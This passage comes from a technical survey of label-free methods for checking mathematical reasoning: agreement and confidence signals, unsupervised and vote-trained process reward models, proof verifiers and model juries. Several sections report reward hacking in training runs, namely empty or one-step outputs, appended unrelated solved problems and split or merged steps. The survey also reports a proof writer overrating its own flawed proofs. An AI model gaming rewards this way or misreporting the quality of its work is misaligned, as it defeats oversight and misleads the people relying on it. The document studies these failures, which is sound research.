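Low answer entropy can also appear before a model has reached its final answer. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, studied methods that save computation by periodically interrupting a solution to ask for the final answer, then stopping once several successive answers agree. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row, but reached the right answer, 46, when allowed to continue.

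Two annotators examined 134 cases in which the answers agreed on a wrong value. The model had actually converged on that value in only 24.6% of them. In 56.7% it had not yet converged, and the remaining 18.7% were artefacts of the answer format. The cases came from one model on MATH-500, with a short agreement window that makes unconverged answers more likely. The percentages may not apply to other models, datasets or window lengths.

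Mo and colleagues also asked the model for its answer in two wordings at the same points. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a solution, but only 16% of the time in the final third. An early answer may therefore depend heavily on the wording of the request. Zhao's experiments allowed up to 150 tokens per completion, compared with 32 in Mo's, which left more room for reasoning but could still cut it short.

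Requiring longer agreement helped only partly. When a method required 12 matching answers before stopping, it stopped 216 times on an answer that the full solution later changed. In 155 of these cases, the full solution reached the right answer, and in only 16 did stopping early keep a right answer that the full solution replaced with a wrong one. Successive answers share earlier steps, like the later rollouts in path-consistency, so they can repeat the same mistakes.

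Confidence worked better than agreement in this setting. None of 3,520 agreement rules met the accuracy and savings targets the team had set in advance. DEER, which stops when the model is confident enough in a trial answer, saved 28.2% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.33 points. When both methods checked the solution at the same points and could lose at most one point of accuracy, confidence saved 13.9% of tokens and agreement saved 0.2%. However, choosing DEER's threshold required problems with known answers, and its score measures confidence in the answer, so it does not show which step is invalid.

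### SCOPE

SCOPE, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, uses step confidence to choose a pseudo-label for reinforcement learning. At each token, it takes the k most likely candidates and calculates

C = −(1/k) Σ log P(candidate).

A higher C means that the model concentrates probability on a few candidates. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. SCOPE averages C over the tokens in each step, then over the steps in the solution, and uses the result as the weight of that solution's vote.

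In the discount example, the three solutions that give 100 would need an average weight more than 5/3 times that of the five that give 96 to outweigh them. That is hard to meet if the model has similar confidence in both methods, and solutions did have similar probabilities in the original self-consistency experiments.

SCOPE also divides the solutions into subgroups and chooses a separate pseudo-label for each subgroup by resampling from the whole pool. It adjusts the subgroup size to balance agreement against label variety. The table compares its average score on four mathematics benchmarks with that of TTRL, which rewards the majority answer.

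| Model | Before training | TTRL | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.5 | 37.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9 | 41.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.7 | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 |

These gains over TTRL are larger than CoVo's, but most of the improvement appeared only when confidence weighting was combined with subgroups. Qwen3-8B scored 52.7% on AIME 2024 and 31.0% on AIME 2025 with the full method, compared with 47.1% and 27.4% with TTRL. Removing the subgroups lowered the full method's scores to 47.9% and 26.9%, and removing confidence weighting instead lowered them to 47.7% and 28.4%.

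The pseudo-labels remained unreliable. In an analysis with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 30.7% of SCOPE's labels matched the known answers during training, compared with 25.4% for TTRL.

Wang and colleagues claim that step confidence corrects logical errors "exactly where they occur", but the method gives each solution only one weight. If nine steps have a confidence of 2.0 and an invalid tenth step has 1.0, the average is 1.9, so the weight falls by 5%. Nothing in the reward shows which step is invalid.

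Focusing on the least certain parts of a solution did not solve this problem. When the team based the weights on the lowest 10% of confidence scores, the improvement disappeared. The team thinks this happened because the method penalised difficult but correct reasoning.

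## Models that judge their own steps

Entropy and confidence measure how readily a model writes a step. For a verdict, the model is instead given a finished step and classifies it as right or wrong. It can therefore reject a step that a vote would accept because every sample contains it, such as the wrong price of 96 in all eight solutions to the discount problem.

This advantage depends on the model making different mistakes when it checks steps than when it writes them. A model that reverses a 20% discount by adding 20% may repeat the error when checking and accept the step.

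### How uPRM scores a candidate error

Gadetsky and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, call their unsupervised PRM uPRM. They train it on verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, which they prompt to give only a "+" or "−" after each step.

To test whether the first error is at step j, the method inserts "+" after each earlier step and "−" after step j, then looks up how probable the model finds these marks. Let pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ be the probabilities of the two marks after step t, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is

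S(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻.

If the candidate is "no error", every step gets a "+" and the score is the sum of all the log pₜ⁺.

For example, a solution might have the steps "20% of 80 is 16", "so the price was 80 + 16 = 96" and "the answer is 96". The model might give these steps "+" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.70.

| First error | Calculation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
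| Step 1 | log 0.05 | −3.00 | 5% |
| Step 2 | log 0.95 + log 0.60 | −0.56 | 57% |
| Step 3 | log 0.95 + log 0.40 + log 0.30 | −2.17 | 11% |
| None | log 0.95 + log 0.40 + log 0.70 | −1.32 | 27% |

The method would choose step 2, which is right.

This rule penalizes long solutions because small error probabilities accumulate across steps. If a correct solution has 25 steps and each gets a "+" probability of 0.9, "no error" has a probability of 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, while "error at step 1" has 10%. The rule would reject the solution at its first step, even though the model assigns every step a high probability of being correct.

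### Joint scoring and its failure

Gadetsky and colleagues apply this rule to single solutions as their baseline judge. To train uPRM, they put about 13 solutions with their marks into one long text and average the scores. The earlier solutions and marks then serve as examples when the model judges the next one. The order is random and the solutions generally answer different problems, so the joint score does not measure whether the solutions agree.

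The examples can also mislead the model. Suppose the first twelve solutions all have a "−" after step 1. The model may continue the pattern and give "−" a probability of 0.99 after step 1 of the thirteenth solution, whatever that step contains. That label would score −0.01, well above the −0.56 that the right label got in the example. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint score became too high when every solution was marked either wrong at its first step or error-free.

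Their correction applies a penalty when too many solutions have either of these two labels. Each solution has a weight of 1 + ½ log(T + 1), where T is its number of steps. If solutions labelled "error at step 1" or "no error" make up more than 75% of the total weight, the method subtracts the excess from the summed score. With twelve solutions of five steps each, nine can have these labels without a penalty. If all twelve do, the average score drops by about 0.47, which would cancel most of the advantage in the example above. The team calls the correction a weak safeguard, and changing the 75% limit did not significantly change the results.

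The limit assumes that a sizable share of solutions go wrong after the first step. This is reasonable for the training solutions, which came from PRM800K, because OpenAI had mostly selected solutions with wrong answers. uPRM doesn't use PRM800K's step labels, but OpenAI still used known answers to choose the solutions.

The checker is a lightly modified copy of the same Qwen model. During training, it proposes an error position for each solution and receives the joint score as its reward. An entropy bonus stops it from becoming certain too early. With a weak bonus, the checker reached the highest joint scores but was almost certain of every position by update 400, which suggests it was exploiting quirks of the score. After training, uPRM judges each solution separately, so it needs no examples.

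### uPRM on ProcessBench

The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions in which each checker located the first error, the percentage of flawless solutions it passed, and the F1 score.

| Source | Judge: located | Judge: passed | Judge: F1 | uPRM: located | uPRM: passed | uPRM: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37 | 75 | 49.8 | 44 | 89 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 33 | 61 | 42.8 | 41 | 72 | 52.6 |
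| OlympiadBench | 22 | 46 | 29.4 | 35 | 55 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19 | 44 | 26.6 | 34 | 48 | 39.8 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points refers to the share of errors located on Omni-MATH, which rose from 19% to 34%. F1 rose by 8.5 to 13.3 points, bringing the average from about 37 to 48. The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scores 56.5.

The judge is a weak baseline because it has to answer with a single mark. *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists an average of 52.2 for the same Qwen model prompted as an ordinary critic, which beats uPRM on all four sources. An ordinary critic can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which probably explains much of the difference. uPRM's training may therefore have recovered some of the ability that the single-mark format suppresses, without adding new ability.

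uPRM also wrongly flags 52% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions. A checker that mistakes unfamiliar reasoning for invalid reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would one that cannot follow the mathematics. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations.

### Choosing answers with uPRM

uPRM looks much better when its task is to choose between finished solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and had several PRMs select one. Average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks was 60.1% with uPRM and 60.0% with a PRM of the same design trained on human labels. The team concludes that uPRM is competitive with supervised PRMs.

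However, this test barely distinguishes good PRMs from poor ones. All ten trained PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, although 69.1% of problems had at least one correct solution available. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 60.4% despite an average F1 of only 31.5 on ProcessBench.

A tree search that used uPRM to decide which partial solutions to continue beat majority voting by 6.9 points with 256 solutions per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and by 4.4 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For larger models, voting was a strong competitor and the tree search lost accuracy, so uPRM helped most when the model writing the solutions was much smaller than the checker.

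### uPRM as a training reward

Using a checker as a reward is a harder test of it, because the model in training can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes and raise its reward without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen models with PURE, an existing method that scores a solution roughly by its worst step. They compared uPRM as a reward with known answers and with the PRM trained on human labels. In the combined runs, 10% of the problems had known answers.

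The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. A dagger means that at least one run failed before the end of training, so the results come from the last checkpoint saved before hacking.

| Model in training | Known answers | Supervised PRM | Supervised PRM and answers | uPRM | uPRM and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Hacked early | 47.2† | 48.6† | 48.2† |
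| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Hacked early | Hacked early | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8† | 46.5† | 47.3 | 47.2 |

With uPRM, both mathematics models finished training without signs of reward hacking, and the 1.5B model scored 4 points higher than with known answers. The supervised PRM failed with all three models. It gave rewards of about 0.65 to empty or extremely short outputs, and Qwen2.5-7B learned to produce them by about iteration 30.

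Qwen2.5-7B also learned to hack uPRM, though only at around iteration 100, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For example, when asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that there are two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3. uPRM gave this a reward of 0.99, which is right as a judgement of validity because the step follows from the problem. The hack worked because the reward measured only whether the steps were valid, not whether they solved the problem. Having known answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the hacking.

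To find out why uPRM was more robust, the team trained another PRM on uPRM's labels with ordinary supervised learning. When trained with this PRM, Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to write empty outputs, but it hacked the reward in a new way by putting the whole solution into one long step. The type of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on how the PRM learned from them.

### SPARK's vote over verifications

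SPARK also trains a checker without known answers, but it takes the verdicts from a larger model than the one it trains. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. Qwen3-32B then checked every solution 16 times, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict on each step, for a total of about a million verifications.

In the version that worked best, Rahman and colleagues took the majority verdict on each step separately. They then randomly picked one verification that matched the majority on every step and used it as a training example. In other versions, they took the majority verdict on each whole solution, or had the verifier criticise and revise a single verification. Each version produced about 63,000 examples.

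The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these examples to make two types of generative PRM, which write their verdicts as text. One type writes only the verdicts, and the other writes an explanation before each verdict. The table shows their average F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of the training verdicts | Verdicts only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
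| Majority over whole-solution verdicts | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same majority, then revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Majority over step verdicts | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verification with the known answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

This vote counts verdicts on a fixed step, whereas self-consistency counts samples that contain the step. It can therefore reject an error that appears in every solution, provided that most verifications flag it. If each verification independently has a 0.6 probability of flagging an invalid step, at least 9 of 16 will flag it about 72% of the time. At 0.4, a majority will flag it only about 14% of the time. Voting thus makes the verifier more reliable only on errors it usually flags, and it misses the rest more often than a single verification would.

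Rahman and colleagues conclude that their method surpasses supervision with known answers, with an F1 of 67.5 against 66.4. The comparison seems uneven because the version with known answers apparently used one verification per solution instead of 16. When both versions used one verification, access to the known answer raised F1 from 63.9 to 66.4. A vote over 16 verifications that all had access to the answer would show whether voting replaces the answer or only improves on a single verification.

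Much of SPARK's advantage over uPRM also seems to come from Qwen3-32B. Both methods train a copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but even with only one Qwen3-32B verification per solution, SPARK's checker scored 63.9, well above uPRM and the 52.2 that the model scored before this training. Voting over step verdicts added another 3.6 points. SPARK thus shows that training can transfer one model's ability to check steps to another without new labels, but not that a model can improve its own checking this way.

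### Training with SPARK and the exploits it invites

Rahman and colleagues used their PRMs as rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had first learned a fixed solution format from 113,000 examples. The basic reward was 1 for a correctly formatted solution that the PRM accepted in full, and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 34.5% before reinforcement learning. It rose to 43.9% with rewards based on known answers, 44.1% with the verdict-only PRM and 47.4% with the PRM that explains its verdicts.

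Averaged over 16 sampled solutions per problem, the PRM with explanations still beat known answers as a reward by 3.7 points, so the 47.4% result is not due to a lucky set of answers. The verdict-only PRM fell about a point behind known answers, even though it scored higher on ProcessBench than the PRM with explanations.

Since the basic reward uses only the verdict on the whole solution, these gains don't show that the step verdicts were useful. Rahman and colleagues tested the step verdicts separately by removing the reward signal from steps whose verdict conflicted with it, so training no longer discouraged steps judged valid in failed solutions or encouraged steps judged invalid in successful ones. Accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 41.1% to 44.0%, which is modest evidence that the step verdicts help.

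The model also found three ways to exploit the rewards:

- **Adding a solved problem.** Without the format rules, the model attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. One response to a question about walking speed ended with a matrix multiplication. The PRMs with step verdicts gave nearly perfect rewards within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero.
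- **Splitting steps.** When 40% of the reward was the share of steps judged valid, the model divided simple arithmetic into many small steps. In one example, a 19-step solution grew to 39 steps. If one step is invalid, this part of the reward is 0.32 for a five-step solution and 0.39 for a 40-step one.
- **Merging steps.** When the method divided the step rewards by the number of steps, the model put everything into a single step.

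The first exploit causes the PRM to misidentify the problem it is checking. The other two work even if every verdict is accurate, because they change how the solution is divided into steps. Format rules and penalties on the number of steps suppressed these exploits, but the team had to discover each exploit before blocking it.

### Checks of checks in DeepSeekMath-V2

Judging the reasoning matters more for proofs than for most mathematics, because proofs often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that lists a proof's problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or gap.

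The process started from human labels. The team collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a model write the proofs, and asked mathematical experts to give each proof in a random sample an overall score rather than scoring individual steps. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

Under this reward, a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting a problem that didn't exist. Experts therefore also rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team used these ratings to train a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. After the team added the meta-verifier's ratings to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scoring accuracy stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself rated the quality, so experts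 might have found a smaller improvement.

The two kinds of check then label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses a proof n times.
2. Every analysis that reports a problem gets m further checks, and it counts as valid if most of them confirm the problem.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a confirmed problem, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

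Unlike SPARK's majority vote, this rule lets a few confirmed objections outweigh many analyses that found nothing. Suppose each of 16 analyses has a 20% chance of noticing a real flaw. A majority would almost never notice it, but at least one analysis would about 97% of the time, and at least two would about 86% of the time. Without the confirmation step, one mistaken objection would be enough to reject a valid proof. But if the verifier never notices a flaw, repeated checks can't help, and the proof gets a 1.

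In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. The resulting model's performance does show that the verdicts were useful. With extensive checking and revision, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't rely on the model's own verdicts, but they do reflect the expert labels used at the start of training as well as the automatic ones.

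### Comparing candidate steps

A model can also compare two possible next steps instead of judging each one alone. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote six candidates for the next step and compared them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins became the next step. Training then made the winner more likely and the candidate with the fewest wins less likely, and the improved model repeated the process.

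The first judge depended on labels. The team trained a PRM on PRM800K, used it to rank candidate steps, and kept about 4,700 pairs for which OpenAI's o1 model gave the same ranking. They used most of these pairs to train the model to judge. Later rounds relied on the model's own comparisons.

Over three rounds, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7B model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72B model. About four fifths of the 72B model's gain came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 70 problems between them. It gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points on each of the other four benchmarks.

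The models got better at solving problems but not at judging steps. On 500 held-out pairs, the 7B model's accuracy went from 92.8% to 92.2%, and the 72B model's was 95.6% both before and after. These figures don't support the upward trend in judging ability that Zhang and colleagues describe. The held-out labels also come from the same combination of PRM and o1, so accuracy on them measures agreement with the original judges. A comparison can't show that a step is valid, because the judge picks one even when both are invalid.

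### The pseudo-label PRM that failed

In September 2026, however, Gan and colleagues reported an average F1 of only 2.1 on ProcessBench for a PRM they had trained partly on pseudo-labels. They conclude that it is difficult to get reliable step supervision from pseudo-labels.

The PRM was trained on human labels for 20% of PRM800K, plus a larger set of solutions without step labels. For those solutions, the labels came from the PRM's own current predictions. A step got a positive label if its predicted probability of being valid was at least 90%, and a negative label if it was at most 10%. Steps in between were ignored. No other model checked the steps, and there was no voting across samples.

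Training on the human labels alone gave an F1 of 56.6, so adding the pseudo-labels ruined a working checker. The PRM began using the pseudo-labels at the start of training, when its predictions had little basis, and each batch held three times as many solutions without step labels as with them. An early tendency to call most steps valid, or most invalid, could then reinforce itself. The identical marks in Gadetsky and colleagues' work are a similar failure, but their method scores positions with a model that doesn't change as the checker learns. SPARK also fixes its labels before training starts.

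An F1 of 2.1 means that the lower of the two accuracies was at most 2.1%, so the PRM located almost no errors or accepted almost no flawless solutions. Gan and colleagues' answer-selection results suggest that it gave most finished solutions nearly the same score. For four of the six models that wrote solutions, selecting answers with this PRM gave an accuracy within 0.2 points of that of a single sample.

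Its scores were still somewhat informative. When it guided a search through partial solutions to MATH-500 problems, accuracy was between 64.4% and 68.2%, compared with 59.8% to 62.3% for the PRM trained on human labels alone. The scores may have ranked some steps correctly even though almost all the scores fell on the same side of the cut-off. The experiment is strong evidence against training a PRM on its own early guesses, but it provides little evidence about verdicts from a capable model or votes over them.

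### Do verdicts fail on the same steps as solutions?

The value of a model's verdicts depends on whether it can catch mistakes that it would make itself. ProcessBench scores don't measure this, because they combine those mistakes with errors that the model would never make. A direct test would sample the judge's own solutions to each problem and count how many contain the invalid step. If the judge accepted rare and common errors equally often, its verdicts would add information where voting fails. If it accepted 10% of the errors that it never makes and 80% of those that it usually makes, its verdicts would repeat most of the vote's mistakes.

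Shao and colleagues observed that when their proof-writing model had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They don't report how often this happened. The proof writer started training as a copy of the verifier, so a lack of checking skill is probably not the whole explanation. A model may judge its own proof more leniently than it would judge the same proof from another source.

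Rewarding honest self-assessment reduced the problem. The reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the self-assessment's score, and the verifier gave both scores. A model that writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect gets 0, while one that correctly explains why its proof fails gets 0.24. After this training, the proofs that the model rated highest were much better than its average proof. But the verifier also graded these proofs, so the comparison would not reveal flaws that both models miss.

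Other evidence on whether models that solve problems better also judge steps better is indirect and mixed. uPRM locates 44% of errors on GSM8K but only 34% on Omni-MATH, whose problems are harder to solve, though harder problems may also contain subtler errors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, problem-solving improved while judging stayed flat, which suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate. However, scores on the judging test were already close to the maximum, and the test had no human step labels.

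SPARK uses a separate verifier, which avoids the leniency a model may show towards its own work. The two models may still make the same mistakes, especially since both belong to the Qwen family.

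## Errors that most samples share

Any method that counts how many samples support a step or an answer depends on the samples making different errors. It fails when most of them make the same mistake, as in the discount example, where five of eight solutions give a price of 96 instead of the correct 100.

### Independent draws from a biased distribution

In ordinary self-consistency, the model draws each rollout independently from the same prompt, so the first eight results on a problem don't change the odds for the ninth. (Path-consistency is an exception, because later rollouts reuse earlier steps.) Independent samples can still repeat a mistake, because the model's most probable result may be wrong. People often call these repeated mistakes correlated errors, even though one sample doesn't influence the next.

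The table shows how often the majority is right on a problem with only two plausible answers, depending on how often a single sample is right.

| Samples in the vote | Single sample right 60% of the time | Single sample right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More samples help on the first problem and hurt on the second, although the draws are equally independent in both.

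Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two effects. Population-majority bias means that the model's most probable answer is wrong. Sampling noise means that the majority in a particular group of samples differs from that most probable answer. Let B be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let V be the chance that the sampled majority differs from it. With two possible answers, the vote is wrong with probability

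U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

This equals V when B = 0 and 1 − V when B = 1, so in the second case only noise can produce the right answer. In the discount example, where each sample is right with probability 3/8, the majority of nine samples is wrong about 78% of the time. It is right the other 22% of the time by chance, which would become rarer with more samples.

The paper also proves that V is at most exp(−2mg²), where m is the number of samples and g is the distance between 1/2 and a single sample's chance of being right. This bound is loose when m is small. With nine samples and g = 0.1, it gives 84%, while the true value is 27%. But the bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, and B does not depend on m, so the vote's error rate over many problems approaches the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is wrong.

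Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. Their training method, PC-Dr.DPO, addresses only the noise. It updates more cautiously when the samples are split, so it is less cautious on a problem where seven of eight samples share a wrong answer than on one where they are evenly divided.

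### When agreement certifies an answer

The right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong ones are spread out. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this into a threshold. Let P be the model's probability of giving the right answer and β its probability of giving the most common wrong one. Then

L = (1 − P)/β

measures how widely the errors spread. It is 1 if every error is the same and 5 if there are five equally likely errors. If the model's most common answer is wrong, its share is β = (1 − P)/L, which can't exceed 1/L. An answer with a share above 1/L must therefore be right.

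In the discount example, all the wrong solutions give 96, so L = 1 and an answer would need a share above 100% to be certified, which is impossible. If the five wrong solutions had given five different prices, L would be 5, and the 3/8 share for 100 would exceed the threshold of 1/5.

To measure L, Khanbayov and Kurban generated charts from known data, so they knew the exact answer to every question. They drew each chart in eight styles and asked three open models that read images the same question about each drawing. Among questions with a wrong majority answer, the median L was 1.33 for two Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2-8B, and L was exactly 1 in 27% to 31% of cases. L is 1.33, for example, if the model misreads all eight drawings and gives the same wrong answer to six of them.

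A median L of 1.33 corresponds to a threshold of 75%, but that threshold is not safe to use as a certificate, because many of the wrong majorities had a lower L and their agreement could exceed 75%. Covering every case would require using the lowest L, which is 1. The theorem is sound, but with these measurements it provides no usable guarantee. Agreement was still informative, since the majority answer was right in 86% to 92% of cases in the highest band of agreement, depending on the model.

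The threshold is also hard to apply because measuring L requires known answers, so someone has to estimate it on one set of problems and assume it holds on another. Another difficulty is that the theorem concerns the model's true probabilities, and small samples overstate the leading answer's probability on average because chance helps decide which answer leads. If the true probabilities are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the leading answer's share averages 67% with two samples and 54% with eight.

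### Redrawing the question

With the charts, changing the input also helped more than taking more samples from the same input. A vote over eight drawings of a chart improved on a single answer, while eight samples from one drawing barely did.

| Model | Single answer | Vote over 8 samples of one drawing | Vote over 8 drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4 | 64.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
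| InternVL2-8B | 56.3 | 57.6 | 62.4 |

Agreement across drawings also predicted whether an answer was right better than agreement across samples did, with an AUROC 0.10 higher on average. Resampling takes every answer from the same distribution, while redrawing the chart changes that distribution, so errors caused by one drawing may not repeat across the others. The two votes used different sampling temperatures, which may account for some of the gap.

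Switching between two plotting libraries caused more than twice as much disagreement as any other change of style. In an earlier version of the experiment, a bug made every chart use the same library, though colours, fonts and other details still varied. Agreement across drawings then predicted correctness slightly worse than agreement across samples, by 0.05. Superficial variety is therefore a poor guide to whether a method will keep samples from sharing an error.

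For a mathematics problem, the nearest equivalent would be to reword the question. This might stop some samples from misreading the discount problem, but the experiment included no reworded text problems. Rewording can also accidentally change the meaning, a risk that redrawing the same data is designed to avoid.

### What carries over to steps

The certificate's proof doesn't require a unique right answer, so it also applies to next steps sampled from the same prefix. Define L over the invalid next steps alone. If the most common next step is invalid, its share is at most 1/L, so if its share is larger, the step must be valid. As before, extra samples reduce noise but not bias, so they make it easier to identify the model's most likely next step, whether or not that step is valid.

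The certificate can never show that a step is invalid, even when support is low. If there are several valid next steps, support for each may fall well below 1/L, and the certificate is then inconclusive. The matching problem also returns for steps from separate rollouts, because they follow different prefixes.

Samples that reach different wrong answers can still share a wrong step. Suppose all five wrong solutions to the discount problem conclude that the shop took off 16, but each makes a different mistake adding it to 80, so they give five different prices. For final answers, L is 5, and the 3/8 share for 100 is enough to certify it. For the claim that the shop took off 16, L is 1, and this invalid step has 5/8 support. A threshold for steps therefore requires measuring L on labelled steps, and Khanbayov and Kurban measured it only for answers.

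### A jury of different models

The best counterargument is that different models tend to make different mistakes, so a panel of models might not agree on an error that one model repeats. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tests this idea with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solves each problem once without seeing the others' work, and the jury's verdict is the most common final answer.

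To compare the jury with PRMs, Liu had Qwen3-235B write twelve candidate solutions to each problem. The jury chose the candidate whose answer had the most support among the four models, and four trained reward models chose from the same twelve. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right. The last row gives the share of problems with at least one right candidate.

| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
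|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over the 12 candidates | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM (scores whole solutions) | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B (writes its verdicts) | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Jury of four models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

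The jury was first or tied for first on all four sets. Its leads over AceMath-72B-RM on MATH-500 and over the 72B PRM on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, could be due to chance, and the AIME sets are small. The clearest improvement over voting came on 674 OlympiadBench problems, where the jury scored 72.6% and the vote 65.4%, but Liu did not run the reward models there.

When Qwen3-235B scored its own twelve candidates from 0 to 10, the highest-scoring one was right less often than the vote on five of seven benchmarks and about as often on the other two. This is further evidence that a model can repeat its mistakes when it judges its own work.

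The jury's advantage comes partly from extra ability, since it adds three strong solvers that the vote lacks. On AIME 2024, the full panel was 70% accurate when it answered directly. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%, and removing Claude and Kimi lowered it to 50%. Liu concedes that the vote does not beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in strength. To separate diversity from ability, Liu compared mixed panels with panels of repeated samples from one model, matched for average accuracy. Mixing models raised accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but changed it by −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

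Agreement among different models was also a less reliable confidence score than agreement among samples from one model. On AIME 2024, its AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts was 0.10 to 0.13 lower. Step-level methods use agreement as a confidence score, so a panel of models that finds more right answers won't necessarily be better at flagging doubtful steps.

### Unanimous and wrong

On 6 of the 198 GPQA problems, all four models gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Two of these answers were right but rejected for their format. In one of the other four, all the models gave an energy as 1,900 kJ/mol where the answer key had 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity per gram. Their calculation may have been sound up to the choice of unit. In another, they all counted 2,500 revolutions of a particle where the key had 3,536, because they had set up the problem in the same way.

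Unanimity is less safe than a rate of 2% or 3% of all problems suggests. Unanimous answers on GPQA were right only 76.9% of the time, which implies that the panel was unanimous on 26 problems and wrong on six of them, or four without the grading artefacts. The grader may have rejected other right answers, because Liu describes GPQA as multiple choice but the examples are free-form answers.

In discussing the GPQA cases, Liu reports no unanimous errors on 530 mathematics problems. This conflicts with the paper's own results, which list unanimous error rates of 0.4% on MATH-500 (about two problems), 1.4% on GSM8K and 4.0% on OlympiadBench. The OlympiadBench rate is higher than the GPQA rate, so shared errors are rare on only some mathematics sets.

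The highest rate was 14.3%, on MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options. Liu says this is because multiple choice forces wrong answers to coincide. Chance agreement is far too rare to explain the rate, because four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 729 times. The models must favor the same wrong options, unless the answer key is wrong.

The jury uses only final answers, so it can't locate an invalid step. Liu's prompt asked each model for numbered steps ending in a named quantity, so intermediate values could have been compared, but the method doesn't use them. Mixing models at the step level can also fail. The wrong diagnosis appeared in half of the solutions from Parulekar and colleagues' four models.

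### How strongly models' errors correlate

Liu also measured error correlation directly by marking each model's answer to every problem as right or wrong and correlating these marks between models.

| Panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from one model | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Three Qwen models | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
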